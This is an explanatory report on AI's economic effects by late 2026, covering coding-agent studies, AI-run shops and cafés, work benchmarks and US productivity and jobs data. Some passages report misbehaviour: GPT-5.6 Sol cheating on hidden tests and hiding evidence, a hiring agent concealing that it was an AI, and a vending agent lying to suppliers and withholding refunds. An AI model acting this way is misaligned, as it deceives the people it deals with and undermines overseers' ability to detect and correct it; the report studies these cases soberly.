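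These shares of code can be larger than AI's share of the work. If an agent writes all the code in a project and a person spends a week deciding what the project should do, AI's share of the code is 100%, but the person still did a week of work. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), the text accompanying the first study's data, estimates that AI raised quarterly online code contributions by only 3.6%.

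### Studies of speed and output

In 2025, METR ran a trial that randomly assigned whether developers could use AI on each task. Experienced developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use early-2025 models, according to the third-party summary *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*.

The result is good evidence against assuming that a tool that writes code quickly also speeds people up. It is weaker evidence about autonomous agents, most of which came later. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR has since gathered new data on how AI accelerates software developers, as part of an effort to better measure AI's effect on AI research.

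Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied far more people, over 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub, with records of when they used AI. They compared each developer's activity before and after adopting a tool with that of similar developers. Their measure of coding activity is the commit, a saved set of changes to a project. Developers who had moved through successive generations of tools made this many more commits:

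| Tools adopted so far | Increase in commits |
|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 40% |
| Interactive agents as well | 140% |
| Autonomous agents as well | 180% |

Commits aren't finished products, though, and releases rose by only about 30%. In four major app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total usage.

This doesn't contradict METR's trial, because the tools were different and METR measured how long a task took, while Demirer and colleagues counted activity. A developer could produce many more commits without finishing any one job sooner, for example by running three agents at once. Commit counts may also overstate the gain if agents save their work in smaller pieces than people do. The number of commits per release more than doubled (2.8 / 1.3 ≈ 2.2), and it is hard to tell how much of the increase was useful work.

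### Where the gain is lost

AI has sped up writing code much more than the other steps in software development. People still have to decide what to build, explain it, check the result, combine it with everyone else's changes and take responsibility for releasing it. Demirer and colleagues describe these people as bottlenecks and estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, which means that AI does not easily replace human effort.

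This number measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, they would be useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. To see what 0.25 implies, suppose that AI work *A* and human effort *H* both start at 1 and count equally. Output is then

*Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3),

where the exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1) / 0.25. If AI work rises to 2.8, as commits did, and human effort stays the same, output rises by about 24%. With an unlimited amount of AI work it would rise by 26%. The equal weights are only an assumption, but the result is close to the 30% rise in releases, and it suggests that even much better coding agents would add little until companies changed the rest of the process.

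Code review is the most visible bottleneck. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* reports that the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%. Because the total also grew, the number with no human review increased about ninefold.

AI took over some of the code review, and the share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance, even after the study adjusted for their size and author. They were accepted as often as other pull requests, so reviewers apparently didn't find them much worse, though reviewers may have had to ask for more corrections.

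The public AI projects in *Comprehension Audits* show a similar but weaker pattern. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI, and the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those with traces. The gap disappears when the count is weighted by contributor, which suggests that a fairly small number of very prolific people account for it.

The lack of extra app usage probably reflects people's limited time for apps, since a new budgeting app mostly takes users from an older one. App marketplace data also leaves out software that companies write for themselves, so it wouldn't show whether AI had improved a bank's internal systems. AI companies are an extreme case because they use much of the code they write to build the next model. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* discusses METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled,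 a gain that wouldn't show up in app store data either.

### Whether coding agents are still narrow

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says people read far too much into METR's chart. He points out that it covers only software and that 50% success is a low bar when unreliability is the main problem with these models. He also credits much of the recent progress to ordinary programs that run and check the code, rather than to the models. He considers Claude Mythos Preview very good at coding but sees no evidence that it can do most of what a person can do in 16 hours.

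METR's tasks are also easier for AI than most jobs are. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin lists several reasons that METR acknowledged. For example, the tasks involve no other agents to coordinate or compete with, and very few punish a single mistake. In the original study, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Those models are old now, but Newsroom America reports that in METR's November update, METR's staff didn't consider any AI-designed evaluation useful.

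There are good reasons to doubt that "narrow" is still the right word for coding agents. METR found similar exponential growth in time horizons in other fields, although from different starting levels. Programming is also less self-contained than chess. An agent that can write and run programs can also analyze a company's sales, file its invoices or operate its website, because computers already do these things.

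Coding agents clearly lack the first of the three kinds of narrowness, since their developers didn't build them for one task. The limits on their role are also weak, because they usually get a whole computer to work with. They are still narrow in what they can do reliably, and Marcus is right that this is a serious limit. But they are reliable at a lot of valuable work, and this kind of narrowness is the most likely to shrink with the next model. Karnofsky's description of AI that is lucrative without dramatically changing the world therefore fits coding agents well, although his description of systems with pretty narrow capabilities does not.

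### Which conditions for ambitious aims the training meets

The first condition in Karnofsky's argument is that AI systems get rewards for results on open-ended work. Coding agents get rewards for results, but only some of their tasks are open-ended. A bug fix is finished when the tests pass, whereas a program can almost always be made a little faster, so an agent trained on speed can keep increasing its reward.

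The condition this training most clearly meets is that the agent is free to choose its methods. It picks its own commands, and the tests usually check only the final result. GPT-5.6 Sol behaves as one would expect if some of those methods were cheats that nobody caught. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats, so training may not be the only cause.

How well GPT-5.6 Sol modeled its overseers is harder to judge. To extract information about hidden tests, it had to represent, in some form, that the tests existed and mattered. But a scoring program is much simpler than a person, and a model can learn to exploit the program without learning anything about the people who wrote it. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol also tried to hide evidence of what it had done. That is more worrying, because hiding evidence is useful only if somebody might look for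 it.

Training for software development now rewards longer plans than training for customer service, where an agent is scored after a few replies. But a task that takes a person a week is still much shorter than Karnofsky's example of designing a car and outselling rivals over several years. If each task is scored separately, training also doesn't reward an agent for collecting money or access that would help only with a later task.

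A coding agent's chance of gaining power depends mostly on what companies connect it to. An agent in a sealed test environment has very little chance, while one that can change a company's live systems has a greater chance than any customer service model.

A model with a limited aim, such as passing a test, could cheat to achieve it. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating therefore isn't good evidence of ambitious aims, but the model did find methods its overseers had forbidden, which Karnofsky's customer service model had hardly any opportunity to do. METR found the obviousness of the cheating somewhat reassuring because it suggests that people would notice worse behavior too. METR said it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

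## A shop and a café run by AI

A shopkeeper's decisions take longer to test than code, which a programmer can check in seconds. The goal is vague, staff and customers have their own plans, and a bad order may do no visible harm until the money runs out months later. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that studies AI safety, has been trying AI on this kind of work with real money. In April 2026 it opened a gift shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, and put an AI agent in charge of each.

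### What the AI controls and what people do

Andon Labs' founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an AI agent named Luna $100,000 and a company credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna had to open a shop and make a profit. Soha's *AI trong kinh doanh*, a Vietnamese account of the launch, reports that the founders didn't tell it what to sell or whom to hire. Luna, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, posted job ads within five minutes of starting. It interviewed applicants by phone, turned down several science students because they had no retail experience, and hired two people. It also controls prices, opening hours and supplier contracts, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*.

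The café's manager, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini. According to Republic World's *Human Barista, AI Boss?*, Mona's instructions were to run the café profitably, be friendly and easygoing, work out the details by itself, and ask for new tools if it needed them. Mona arranged electricity and internet, got permits for food handling and outdoor seating, advertised for baristas, and opened accounts with wholesalers. In both the shop and the café, a lead agent acts as chief executive and leaves purchasing, logistics and messages to other agents, according to Fortune.

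People make the coffee, fill the shelves and serve customers. They also do more of the managing than "run by AI" suggests. The founders signed Luna's lease and helped with permits. Andon Labs legally employs the shop's staff, and when Luna cancels a shift, people at the company handle the pay, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Luna refers some questions to humans it calls "the Board", for example when a tool breaks or the strategy is unclear, according to Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name.

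Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes IEEE Spectrum, in which one clerk said he was almost running the shop himself, alongside "an AI that has a checklist". He sometimes ignores Luna's requests to check something in the back because he doesn't want to leave the shop floor unattended. With this much help from staff, the managers' successes are hard to credit to AI alone, and their losses might have been larger without it.

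### Takings and losses

| Date in 2026 | Business | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Late April | Shop | About $13,000 lost |
| By May 12 | Café | Over $5,700 in sales, and under $5,000 left of about $21,000 |
| September | Shop | $60,000 left of $100,000 |
| November | Café | Fewer than 10 purchases on most days |

The shop's figures come from bzh.life and an SFGate reporter's account of a visit, quoted on Slashdot. The café's figures come from Republic World and Tuutti (2026), *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*.

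The shop's bank balance probably makes it look healthier than it is. Five months' rent, $37,500, accounts for nearly all of the $40,000 drop in the balance. But the shop also needs stock and clerks, who earn $22–24 an hour according to Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026). SFGate also found that the shop's revenue was far below the cost of running the AI. Somebody else, presumably Andon Labs, must be paying some of these bills.

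Luna's estimate that the shop needed about $500 a day in sales to break even was too low. Rent is about $250 a day and one clerk costs about $184 for eight hours, which comes to about $434 before the cost of goods. If the goods cost half of what customers pay for them, the shop needs closer to $1,000 a day.

The café took in about $240 a day in its first three and a half weeks, if it opened every day. Ten purchases a day at $10 each would bring in $100, so its revenue has probably fallen by more than half, perhaps because fewer people now come out of curiosity. Tuutti reports that on many days the AI's running costs match or exceed the revenue.

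Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. The losses don't prove that a person would have done better, because a new boutique with this rent might lose money under any manager, and neither business can be compared with a closely similar business run by people. Andon Labs also gains from the publicity whether or not it sells anything. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing the start-up.

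### The managers' mistakes

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and this limit is called its context window. An agent that works for months produces far more text than that, so the program around it has to drop or shorten older messages. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspects that this caused much of Mona's overbuying, which included 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) quotes her as saying that once an old order is outside the window, Mona "completely forgets what she has ordered in the past".

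Luna had the same trouble with its own rules. In August it dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after being reminded of the policy, which it had written and then forgotten, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026).

A better memory wouldn't have prevented all the mistakes. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of Mona ordering 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. Luna repeatedly mistakes an electrical cover in photos of the shop floor for a loose coaster and asks a clerk to pick it up. Anyone who had spent an hour in either place would avoid these mistakes. Others look like bad judgment,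 such as when Luna ordered 1,000 toilet-seat covers for the staff bathroom and then put them on sale.

The staff seem to like their managers anyway. A barista who keeps a "wall of shame" for Mona's purchases says in Dagens PS's *Stockholms-fiket som drivs av AI-Mona* that Mona is a surprisingly good boss and that the café is nicer than others where he has worked. The shop clerk calls Luna a "decent manager" and praises its flexibility about time off. Both agents do well at jobs with a clear end, such as getting a permit or answering a request for a day off, but badly when a decision depends on dozens of earlier ones.

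### Vending machines, simulated and real

Andon Labs' simulations make it easier to compare models, because every model faces the same conditions. In Vending-Bench 2, a model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. Suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late or not at all, and customers demand refunds. The score is the money the model has at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* gives Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, and says even the top models earn only a small fraction of that.

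Claude Opus 4 had already beaten the human baseline on the original Vending-Bench in May 2025, according to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of Andon Labs' account of its work. This needn't conflict with the low scores on the second version, which is harder. The $63,000 is also an estimate of what good play could earn, and a person playing the game might earn far less.

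Real vending machines followed, and the first, in Anthropic's San Francisco lunchroom, lost money. It was run by a version of Claude called Claudius, which claimed to be a human in a blue blazer and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a large loss. According to Slashdot, Wall Street Journal reporters later talked an AI vending machine into giving away its whole inventory. Simulated customers may never try anything like that, so a model that scores well in a simulation may still run a real shop badly.

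Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from staff. By the end of 2025, according to technews, the best models could run a vending machine at a profit. That was quick progress, but a vending machine has no clerks to schedule and needs much less stock than a shop.

In another test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models invent their own companies and compete to make the most profit in the real world. Eight of the companies, including a same-day printer of funeral programs, made 11 sales between them and lost a total of $1,142. All eight lost money, though the sums are tiny and these companies may not be typical.

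### Office projects and freelance jobs

*AA-Briefcase v1.1*, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, describes a test of AI agents on office work. The test has four projects that each last several weeks, with 91 tasks and thousands of files in total. An agent works through a project week by week and has to produce spreadsheets, presentations and memos. The information it needs is scattered across emails, chat threads and meeting transcripts, much as it would be in a real company.

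Each task has a rubric, a list of things the work must get right. In the June 2026 launch results, Claude Fable 5 had the highest pass rate but met every criterion on only 3% of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met even half the criteria.

The 3% figure understates how good the work is. If a task had 20 criteria and a model had an 84% chance of meeting each, independently of the others, it would meet all 20 about 3% of the time (0.84²⁰ ≈ 0.03). Work that is 84% right might be a useful draft, but somebody has to find the other 16%, and for a long memo that could take nearly as long as writing it.

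Artificial Analysis also ranks models by Elo, a rating system from chess. Graders compare two models' work on the same task, and the model whose work they prefer gains rating points. It gains more if the other model had a higher rating. These comparisons capture qualities that a rubric can miss, such as clear presentation, but they can't show whether the work is good enough to use, because graders may be choosing between two bad memos.

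The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on entire freelance jobs. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI collected 240 real projects that had taken professionals over 6,000 hours, in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare an agent's work with the paid professional's and judge whether a client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects where the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

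The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects, or six, when *Remote Labor Index*, the paper introducing the test, came out. Eight months later the best result was 16%, or about 38 projects, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

The automated share could be smaller than 16% if measured by the projects' dollar value. The automation rate counts a $100 logo and a $5,000 animation equally, and agents may be better at the logo. The projects were worth $144,000 in total, or $600 on average, but Scale AI puts the median at $200, so a minority of large jobs accounts for much of the value.

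### Why messy tasks are hard to train for

Developers can't train an agent to run a café the way they train one to fix a bug, with many quick attempts at the same problem. They can't rerun April with a different menu and the same customers, and each year of experience takes a full year to collect.

The results are also noisy. Suppose a café's sales average $240 a day and typically vary by $100 (the standard deviation, *σ*). The owner wants to know whether a new menu raises average sales by 10%, or $24 (*δ*). To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, the owner must try each menu for about

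15.7 × *σ*² / *δ*²

days. That comes to about 270 days with each menu, to settle a single decision. Mona makes many decisions a day, and the final profit hardly reveals which of them helped. If training rewarded Mona for a profitable month, it would also reinforce the egg order.

Training an agent in simulation avoids the wait for real results, since a computer can simulate thousands of years of vending. But the agent then learns what works on simulated suppliers and customers, and real customers, such as reporters looking for a story, may behave quite differently. Developers could instead have a second model score office work against rubrics. This is much faster than waiting for a client, but it rewards any fault that the second model overlooks.

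### Whether the gap is closing

People who expect AI to catch up on messy work can point to the Remote Labor Index, where success on freelance work rose from 2.5% to 16% in eight months. OpenAI's researchers saw success on delegated tasks of four to eight hours rise from 13% to 35% in seven months. Because the starting points differ, it is useful to compare the odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds multiplied by about 7.4 for the freelance work and about 3.6 for the delegated tasks. By this crude comparison, AI improved faster at freelance work, even though a person has to judge the results.

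The comparison has problems, though. A very low score can jump when models acquire one missing skill, such as producing a usable 3D file, and OpenAI's researchers may have started to delegate harder tasks. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, also found that the tasks in the Remote Labor Index and two similar tests were well defined and relatively self-contained. They expect higher scores to go along with real usefulness but not to mean that AI can do a whole profession. A freelancer also has to find clients, work out what they really want, and adapt when they change their minds partway through a job.

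Part of the dispute is about what "closing" means. If AI's progress on messy work follows the same path as its progress on programming, but two years behind, its success on messy work will keep rising while the delay stays at two years. The rise matters to a firm deciding what to automate, but someone asking whether AI has overcome its difficulty with messy work would look at the delay. Nobody has a long enough record of messy tasks, measured in the same way as programming, to estimate that delay well.

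Andon Labs expects its shop and café to become profitable eventually and says both improve with each better model, according to technews. That may be true, but the café had few customers in November, which doesn't yet support the claim. The evidence that AI is catching up is fairly good for self-contained work that a person has to judge, but much weaker for work that continues for months and depends on other people.

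### Deception for small goals

Luna's job ads did not mention that it was an AI. Soha quotes its reason: the information would confuse applicants and might put off good ones before they had read about the role. Some candidates still didn't know during the interview. When one asked whether its camera was off, Luna answered that it was an AI and had no face. This was a fairly mild deception, of a kind that human recruiters also practice, because Luna told the truth whenever somebody asked directly.

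An agent in an earlier vending simulation behaved worse. Republic World reports that it promised customers refunds it never paid and lied to suppliers about competitors' prices to get a better deal. Karnofsky imagined that his television assistant might lie in almost exactly this way when it emailed a seller about a rival offer. The vending agent needed no plan beyond buying cheaper stock and making more money.

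It is unclear how much a model's lies in a simulation reveal about how it would behave elsewhere. Vending-Bench instructs the model to do whatever it takes to maximize its bank balance after a year, and a model that treats the test as a game could bluff in it and still be honest elsewhere, as people who play poker can be. But employers also give vague and aggressive instructions, and a company that deploys a model that is honest only when told to be has to remember to include that instruction.

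Profit is also an open-ended goal, and Luna has money, a free choice of methods and the authority to hire people. In principle, Luna meets more of the conditions for ambitious aims than any customer service system. But its goal comes from an instruction, which Andon Labs can rewrite, and training may have given the underlying model quite different habits. The agents in the August 2025 report regularly put pleasing customers ahead of profit, even though their task was to make a profit. That looks more like a habit from training on people's ratings than the single-minded pursuit of money.

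Andon Labs built Vending-Bench as part of its tests for dangerous abilities, because an AI that could earn money on its own might spend it on aims that nobody gave it. An agent that forgets what it ordered last week is unlikely to carry out a secret plan lasting years. A longer memory would stop Mona from reordering napkins, but it would also help an agent keep up a lie to a supplier for months. In September 2026, the company began offering outsiders Pion, the platform behind its own businesses, which gives agents access to email, phones and bank accounts. The company concedes that large numbers of unattended businesses could cause more accidents, and argues that strong automatic monitoring has to come first.

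## The United States economy, 2022 to 2026

A shop run by AI can lose money for reasons unrelated to AI, such as high rent. Such factors mostly average out across a whole economy, so national statistics are a better test of whether AI is still "not dramatically world-changing". About a quarter of American firms were using AI by late 2026, and companies were spending enough on data centers to affect the country's growth rate. But productivity was growing about as fast as it had since 2019, and AI had little visible effect on most employment figures.

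### How many firms use AI

Every two weeks the Census Bureau sends a short survey to about 200,000 businesses. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that 3.7% of firms said in September 2023 that they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. By late 2025 the share was about 10%.

In November 2025 the Census Bureau then changed the question to ask about AI in "any of its business functions" (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*), and the share jumped to about 18%. A bakery that uses a chatbot only to write its advertisements might answer no to the old question and yes to the new one. The new wording therefore probably accounts for about 8 percentage points of the rise since 2023.

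In the newest survey results, collected from October 19 to November 1, 2026, 24.2% of US firms reported using AI, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. The figure was 24.6% two weeks earlier, but the survey's wording had changed again in between. A presidential order told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", so the survey now uses that term, and the share of firms answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%. Among firms that answered yes or no, the share saying yes rose from 27.2% to 28.1%. The small drop in the overall figure is therefore weak evidence that any firms stopped using AI.

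Large firms are much more likely to use AI than small ones. Willison averaged the six surveys up to early October and found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with between 21% and 24% of firms with fewer than 50. Most firms are small, so a simple count of firms understates how many people work at one that uses AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, corrects for this by weighting firms by their number of employees.

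Other researchers count different things. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) includes a survey of workers. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) counts businesses that pay for AI, apparently using data from the corporate card company Ramp, whose customers may be keener on new technology than most businesses. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. Goldman Sachs surveyed former participants in its small-business program, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026).

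| What the figure counts | Date | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI in any function | October–November 2026 | 24% | IBTimes UK |
| The same, weighted by employees | November 2025–January 2026 | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| Workers using generative AI for work | November 2025 | 41% | Allen |
| Businesses paying for AI | September 2026 | Over 50% | St. Louis Fed |
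| Firms in the executive survey | Early 2026 | 69% | Yotzov and colleagues |
| Goldman Sachs program alumni | August 2026 | 86% | The Tribune |

The Census figure is the best one for firms because its sample is representative, but it probably misses some use. An owner may not know that an employee asks a chatbot to rewrite emails. The Goldman Sachs figure doesn't apply to small businesses in general.

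Most of this use is shallow. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, more than two-thirds of executives used AI regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. That is about 4% of a 40-hour week, so even if AI let them do twice as much in that time, they would get only about 4% more done. Of the Goldman Sachs alumni who used AI, 18% said they had fully integrated it into their core operations.

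### What AI revenue can show

AI companies' sales are good evidence for the "lucrative" half of Karnofsky's description, because customers rarely keep paying for something useless. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) found that businesses that connected Anthropic's models to their own software weren't very sensitive to price. The tasks they used the models for most often tended to cost more than the rarer ones. Anthropic sells these models, but the finding is based on customers' behavior rather than their opinions of the product.

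AI companies' revenue is a poor guide to how much AI has changed the economy. The United States produces more than $30 trillion of goods and services a year, so $100 billion in sales is only about a third of 1% of output. Statisticians also subtract what a business spends on AI subscriptions when they calculate its contribution to gross domestic product (GDP). If an insurer pays $1 million for subscriptions, GDP rises by more than the AI company's own contribution only if the value of the insurer's output rises by more than $1 million.

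AI can be useful without raising GDP. A free chatbot that helps somebody fix a boiler adds nothing to it, and may reduce it if the person would otherwise have called a plumber.

### Growth from building data centers

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest in three years, according to The Standard's *US third-quarter GDP growth revised sharply higher* (2026). The government's first estimate had been 3.4%. Business spending on equipment rose at a rate of 21.8%. Spending on computers and related equipment rose at a rate of 37.4% in the first estimate, according to Rainey's *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (2026).

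It would be easy to conclude that AI produced most of the growth. Freedom Bunker's *Q3 GDP Revised Sharply Higher To 4.3%* (2026), a repost of market commentary, suggests that even an earlier estimate of 65% was conservative. It also breaks the growth rate down:

| Part of GDP | Contribution in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Consumer spending | +2.78 |
| Fixed investment, such as equipment, software and buildings | +2.10 |
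| Additions to inventories | +1.64 |
| Government | +0.97 |
| Exports minus imports | −3.21 |
| **Total** | **4.28** |

The site's combined total for investment and inventories, about 3.7 points or 87% of growth, is misleading because much of the equipment is imported. If a company buys $1 billion of servers from Taiwan, investment and imports each rise by $1 billion, and GDP doesn't change. The same is true if the servers are still in a warehouse and count as inventories.

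Business investment contributed a little over 2 percentage points to GDP growth, while imports subtracted about 2.6. Rainey reports that imports of AI-related goods such as chips surged, but not all the extra imports were necessarily for AI. The direct contribution of building data centers was therefore probably well under 2 points, and conceivably close to zero. It is unlikely to have been exactly zero, because American builders, electricians and chip designers add to GDP when they work on a data center.

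AI has also had indirect effects. The Standard says the stock market had boosted spending by richer households before a recent fall in AI shares. But Rainey says data centers crowded out home building, and residential investment fell at a rate of 3.3%.

One quarter is also a short time in which to look for AI's effect on growth. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) charts growth rates since the start of 2025, which include 0.1% and 0.2% as well as 4%. Someone who looked for AI's effect in the last quarter of 2025, when growth was 0.2%, might have concluded that there was none.

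Building a data center adds to GDP even if nobody ever runs a model there. But construction adds to growth only while spending on it keeps increasing. If companies spend $500 billion on data centers this year and $500 billion next year, construction adds nothing to next year's growth. Using AI can raise output for much longer, as long as each worker or machine produces more with it. Productivity statistics are the natural place to look for those gains.

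### Productivity since 2019

The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that labor productivity, or output per hour of work, grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter, with output up 3.7% and hours almost flat. Quarterly figures vary a lot, though, and the government often revises them. It raised its second-quarter estimate from 1.4% to 2.1%, and it published the third-quarter figure before the large revision to GDP.

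Productivity growth over a full year is steadier, at 2.1% in the third quarter after 2.2% in the second, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019. After almost seven years of faster growth, an hour of work produces nearly 5% more than it would have at the old rate.

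AI probably explains only a small part of the faster productivity growth since 2019. The faster growth began three years before ChatGPT, and the latest yearly growth is no higher than the average since 2019. If AI had started to add a lot to productivity in 2024 or 2025, recent growth should be above that average, unless something else had slowed at the same time.

Labor productivity also rises when workers get more equipment, so a boom in data centers could look like a gain from using AI. Total factor productivity removes this effect, which makes it a better measure of such gains.

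Another way to estimate AI's effect is to survey executives. Yotzov and colleagues found that nine in ten reported no effect of AI on productivity or employment at their firms over the past three years. The survey has since grown to almost 9,000 executives and finance chiefs in seven countries. *Парадоксът на 2026* (24 Chasa, 2026), a Bulgarian newspaper article that also promotes an AI course, says the October revision puts AI's effect on annual productivity growth at 0.2%. If that means 0.2 percentage points and applies to the United States, AI would account for about a tenth of current productivity growth. The executives are guessing, but a tenth seems plausible given how little most of them use AI.

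### Jobs for young workers

The Census Bureau has twice asked firms whether AI changed their total employment. In the round that ended in February 2026, 2.3% reported an increase, 2.0% a decrease and 95.7% no change, according to Tabarrok. The answers were similar two years earlier. These results don't rule out a large effect on a small group, and economists worry most about people starting their careers.

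*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to compare employment in occupations grouped by how much of the work AI could do. In the first version of the paper, employment of workers aged 22–25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones since late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations was stable or growing. The decline was concentrated in jobs where people use AI to automate work rather than to assist them.

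One explanation is that AI is best at knowledge people get from books and courses, which is most of what a new graduate offers. An experienced accountant also knows which clients exaggerate their expenses. This explanation fits what happened to junior radiologists at iKang. It fits less well with Brynjolfsson's earlier study of support agents, where beginners gained most from AI, though a firm that gets more from each beginner may hire fewer of them.

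The timing weakens the case that AI caused the decline in young programmers' employment. The decline began around the time ChatGPT appeared, when very few firms used AI. Interest rates had been rising since March 2022, technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, and a tax change had made it more expensive to employ American software developers. All of these would have hurt young programmers even without AI.

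Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen tried to rule out other causes by comparing workers within the same firm. If high interest rates make a bank hire fewer people of every kind, the comparison removes that effect, but it doesn't remove the effect of a shock that hits only some occupations, such as a general surplus of young programmers. They also found a decline when they left out technology firms, so pandemic hiring is less likely to explain all of it.

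In October 2025 the Yale Budget Lab looked at the whole labor market and found no clear disruption since ChatGPT's release. The mix of occupations was changing only slightly faster than it had when computers and the internet spread. This finding is compatible with a decline in employment among young people in a few exposed occupations, because that group is too small to move the total much. What caused that decline is still disputed.

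Low hiring can hurt young people even if nobody loses a job. The Standard describes layoffs as historically low and hiring as moderate, a combination that protects people who already have jobs but hurts those looking for their first. To blame AI with confidence, one would want to see the gap between these groups grow at firms after they adopted AI, but not at similar firms that didn't.

### A check from Denmark

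For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software developers, teachers, journalists and customer support staff, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared how pay and hours changed after chatbots arrived for workers who used them and workers who didn't.

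The paper found practically no effect on pay or hours, and its first version ruled out average effects larger than 1%. Many workers used chatbots, 83% when employers encouraged it and 47% otherwise. But users saved only about 3% of their working time on average, far less than in the best-known experiments, and hardly any of that gain showed up in their pay.

A 3% time saving would be hard to see in national productivity. If the 41% of American workers who use generative AI for work all saved 3% of their time and spent it on equally productive work, output would rise by about 1.2%, or 0.4% a year over three years. This estimate is probably too high because the Danish study covered occupations where AI is especially useful.

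The Danish data end in 2024, so they cover people asking a chatbot for help, not agents that do whole tasks. They are strong evidence that the first two years of chatbots changed little for most workers, but weaker evidence about 2026.

### Acemoglu's estimate

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, calculated how much current AI might eventually add in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). His calculation rests on a simple rule:

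productivity gain = share of output in affected tasks × average cost saving in those tasks.

If haircuts are 1% of the economy, a new tool that makes them 10% cheaper can cut the economy's total costs by 0.1%.

Acemoglu started from an estimate that AI could affect tasks worth about 20% of output. He assumed that it would be profitable to automate about 23% of those within ten years, which gives 20% × 23%, or about 4.6%. Experiments suggested that AI cuts labor costs by 27% in the tasks it affects. Labor is only a little over half of the total cost, so the overall saving is about 14.4%. The result is

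4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66%

over the whole ten years, or less than 0.07% a year. Acemoglu thought even this was too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and check, and he put the gain below 0.53% after allowing for harder ones.

The 23% looks like the weakest number because it comes from a study of computer vision, where a firm often has to pay for a custom system. A firm that wants a language model can subscribe to one in minutes. If the executives' estimate of 0.2 points a year is right, the total would reach about 0.6% in three years, which is close to what Acemoglu expected in ten.

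With larger inputs, savings can be large enough to make the simple rule inaccurate, so the last column below uses a slightly different one. If total costs fall by a share *x*, the same resources can produce 1 / (1 − *x*) times as much.

| Output in affected tasks | Cost saving in them | Total saving | Extra growth per year for ten years |
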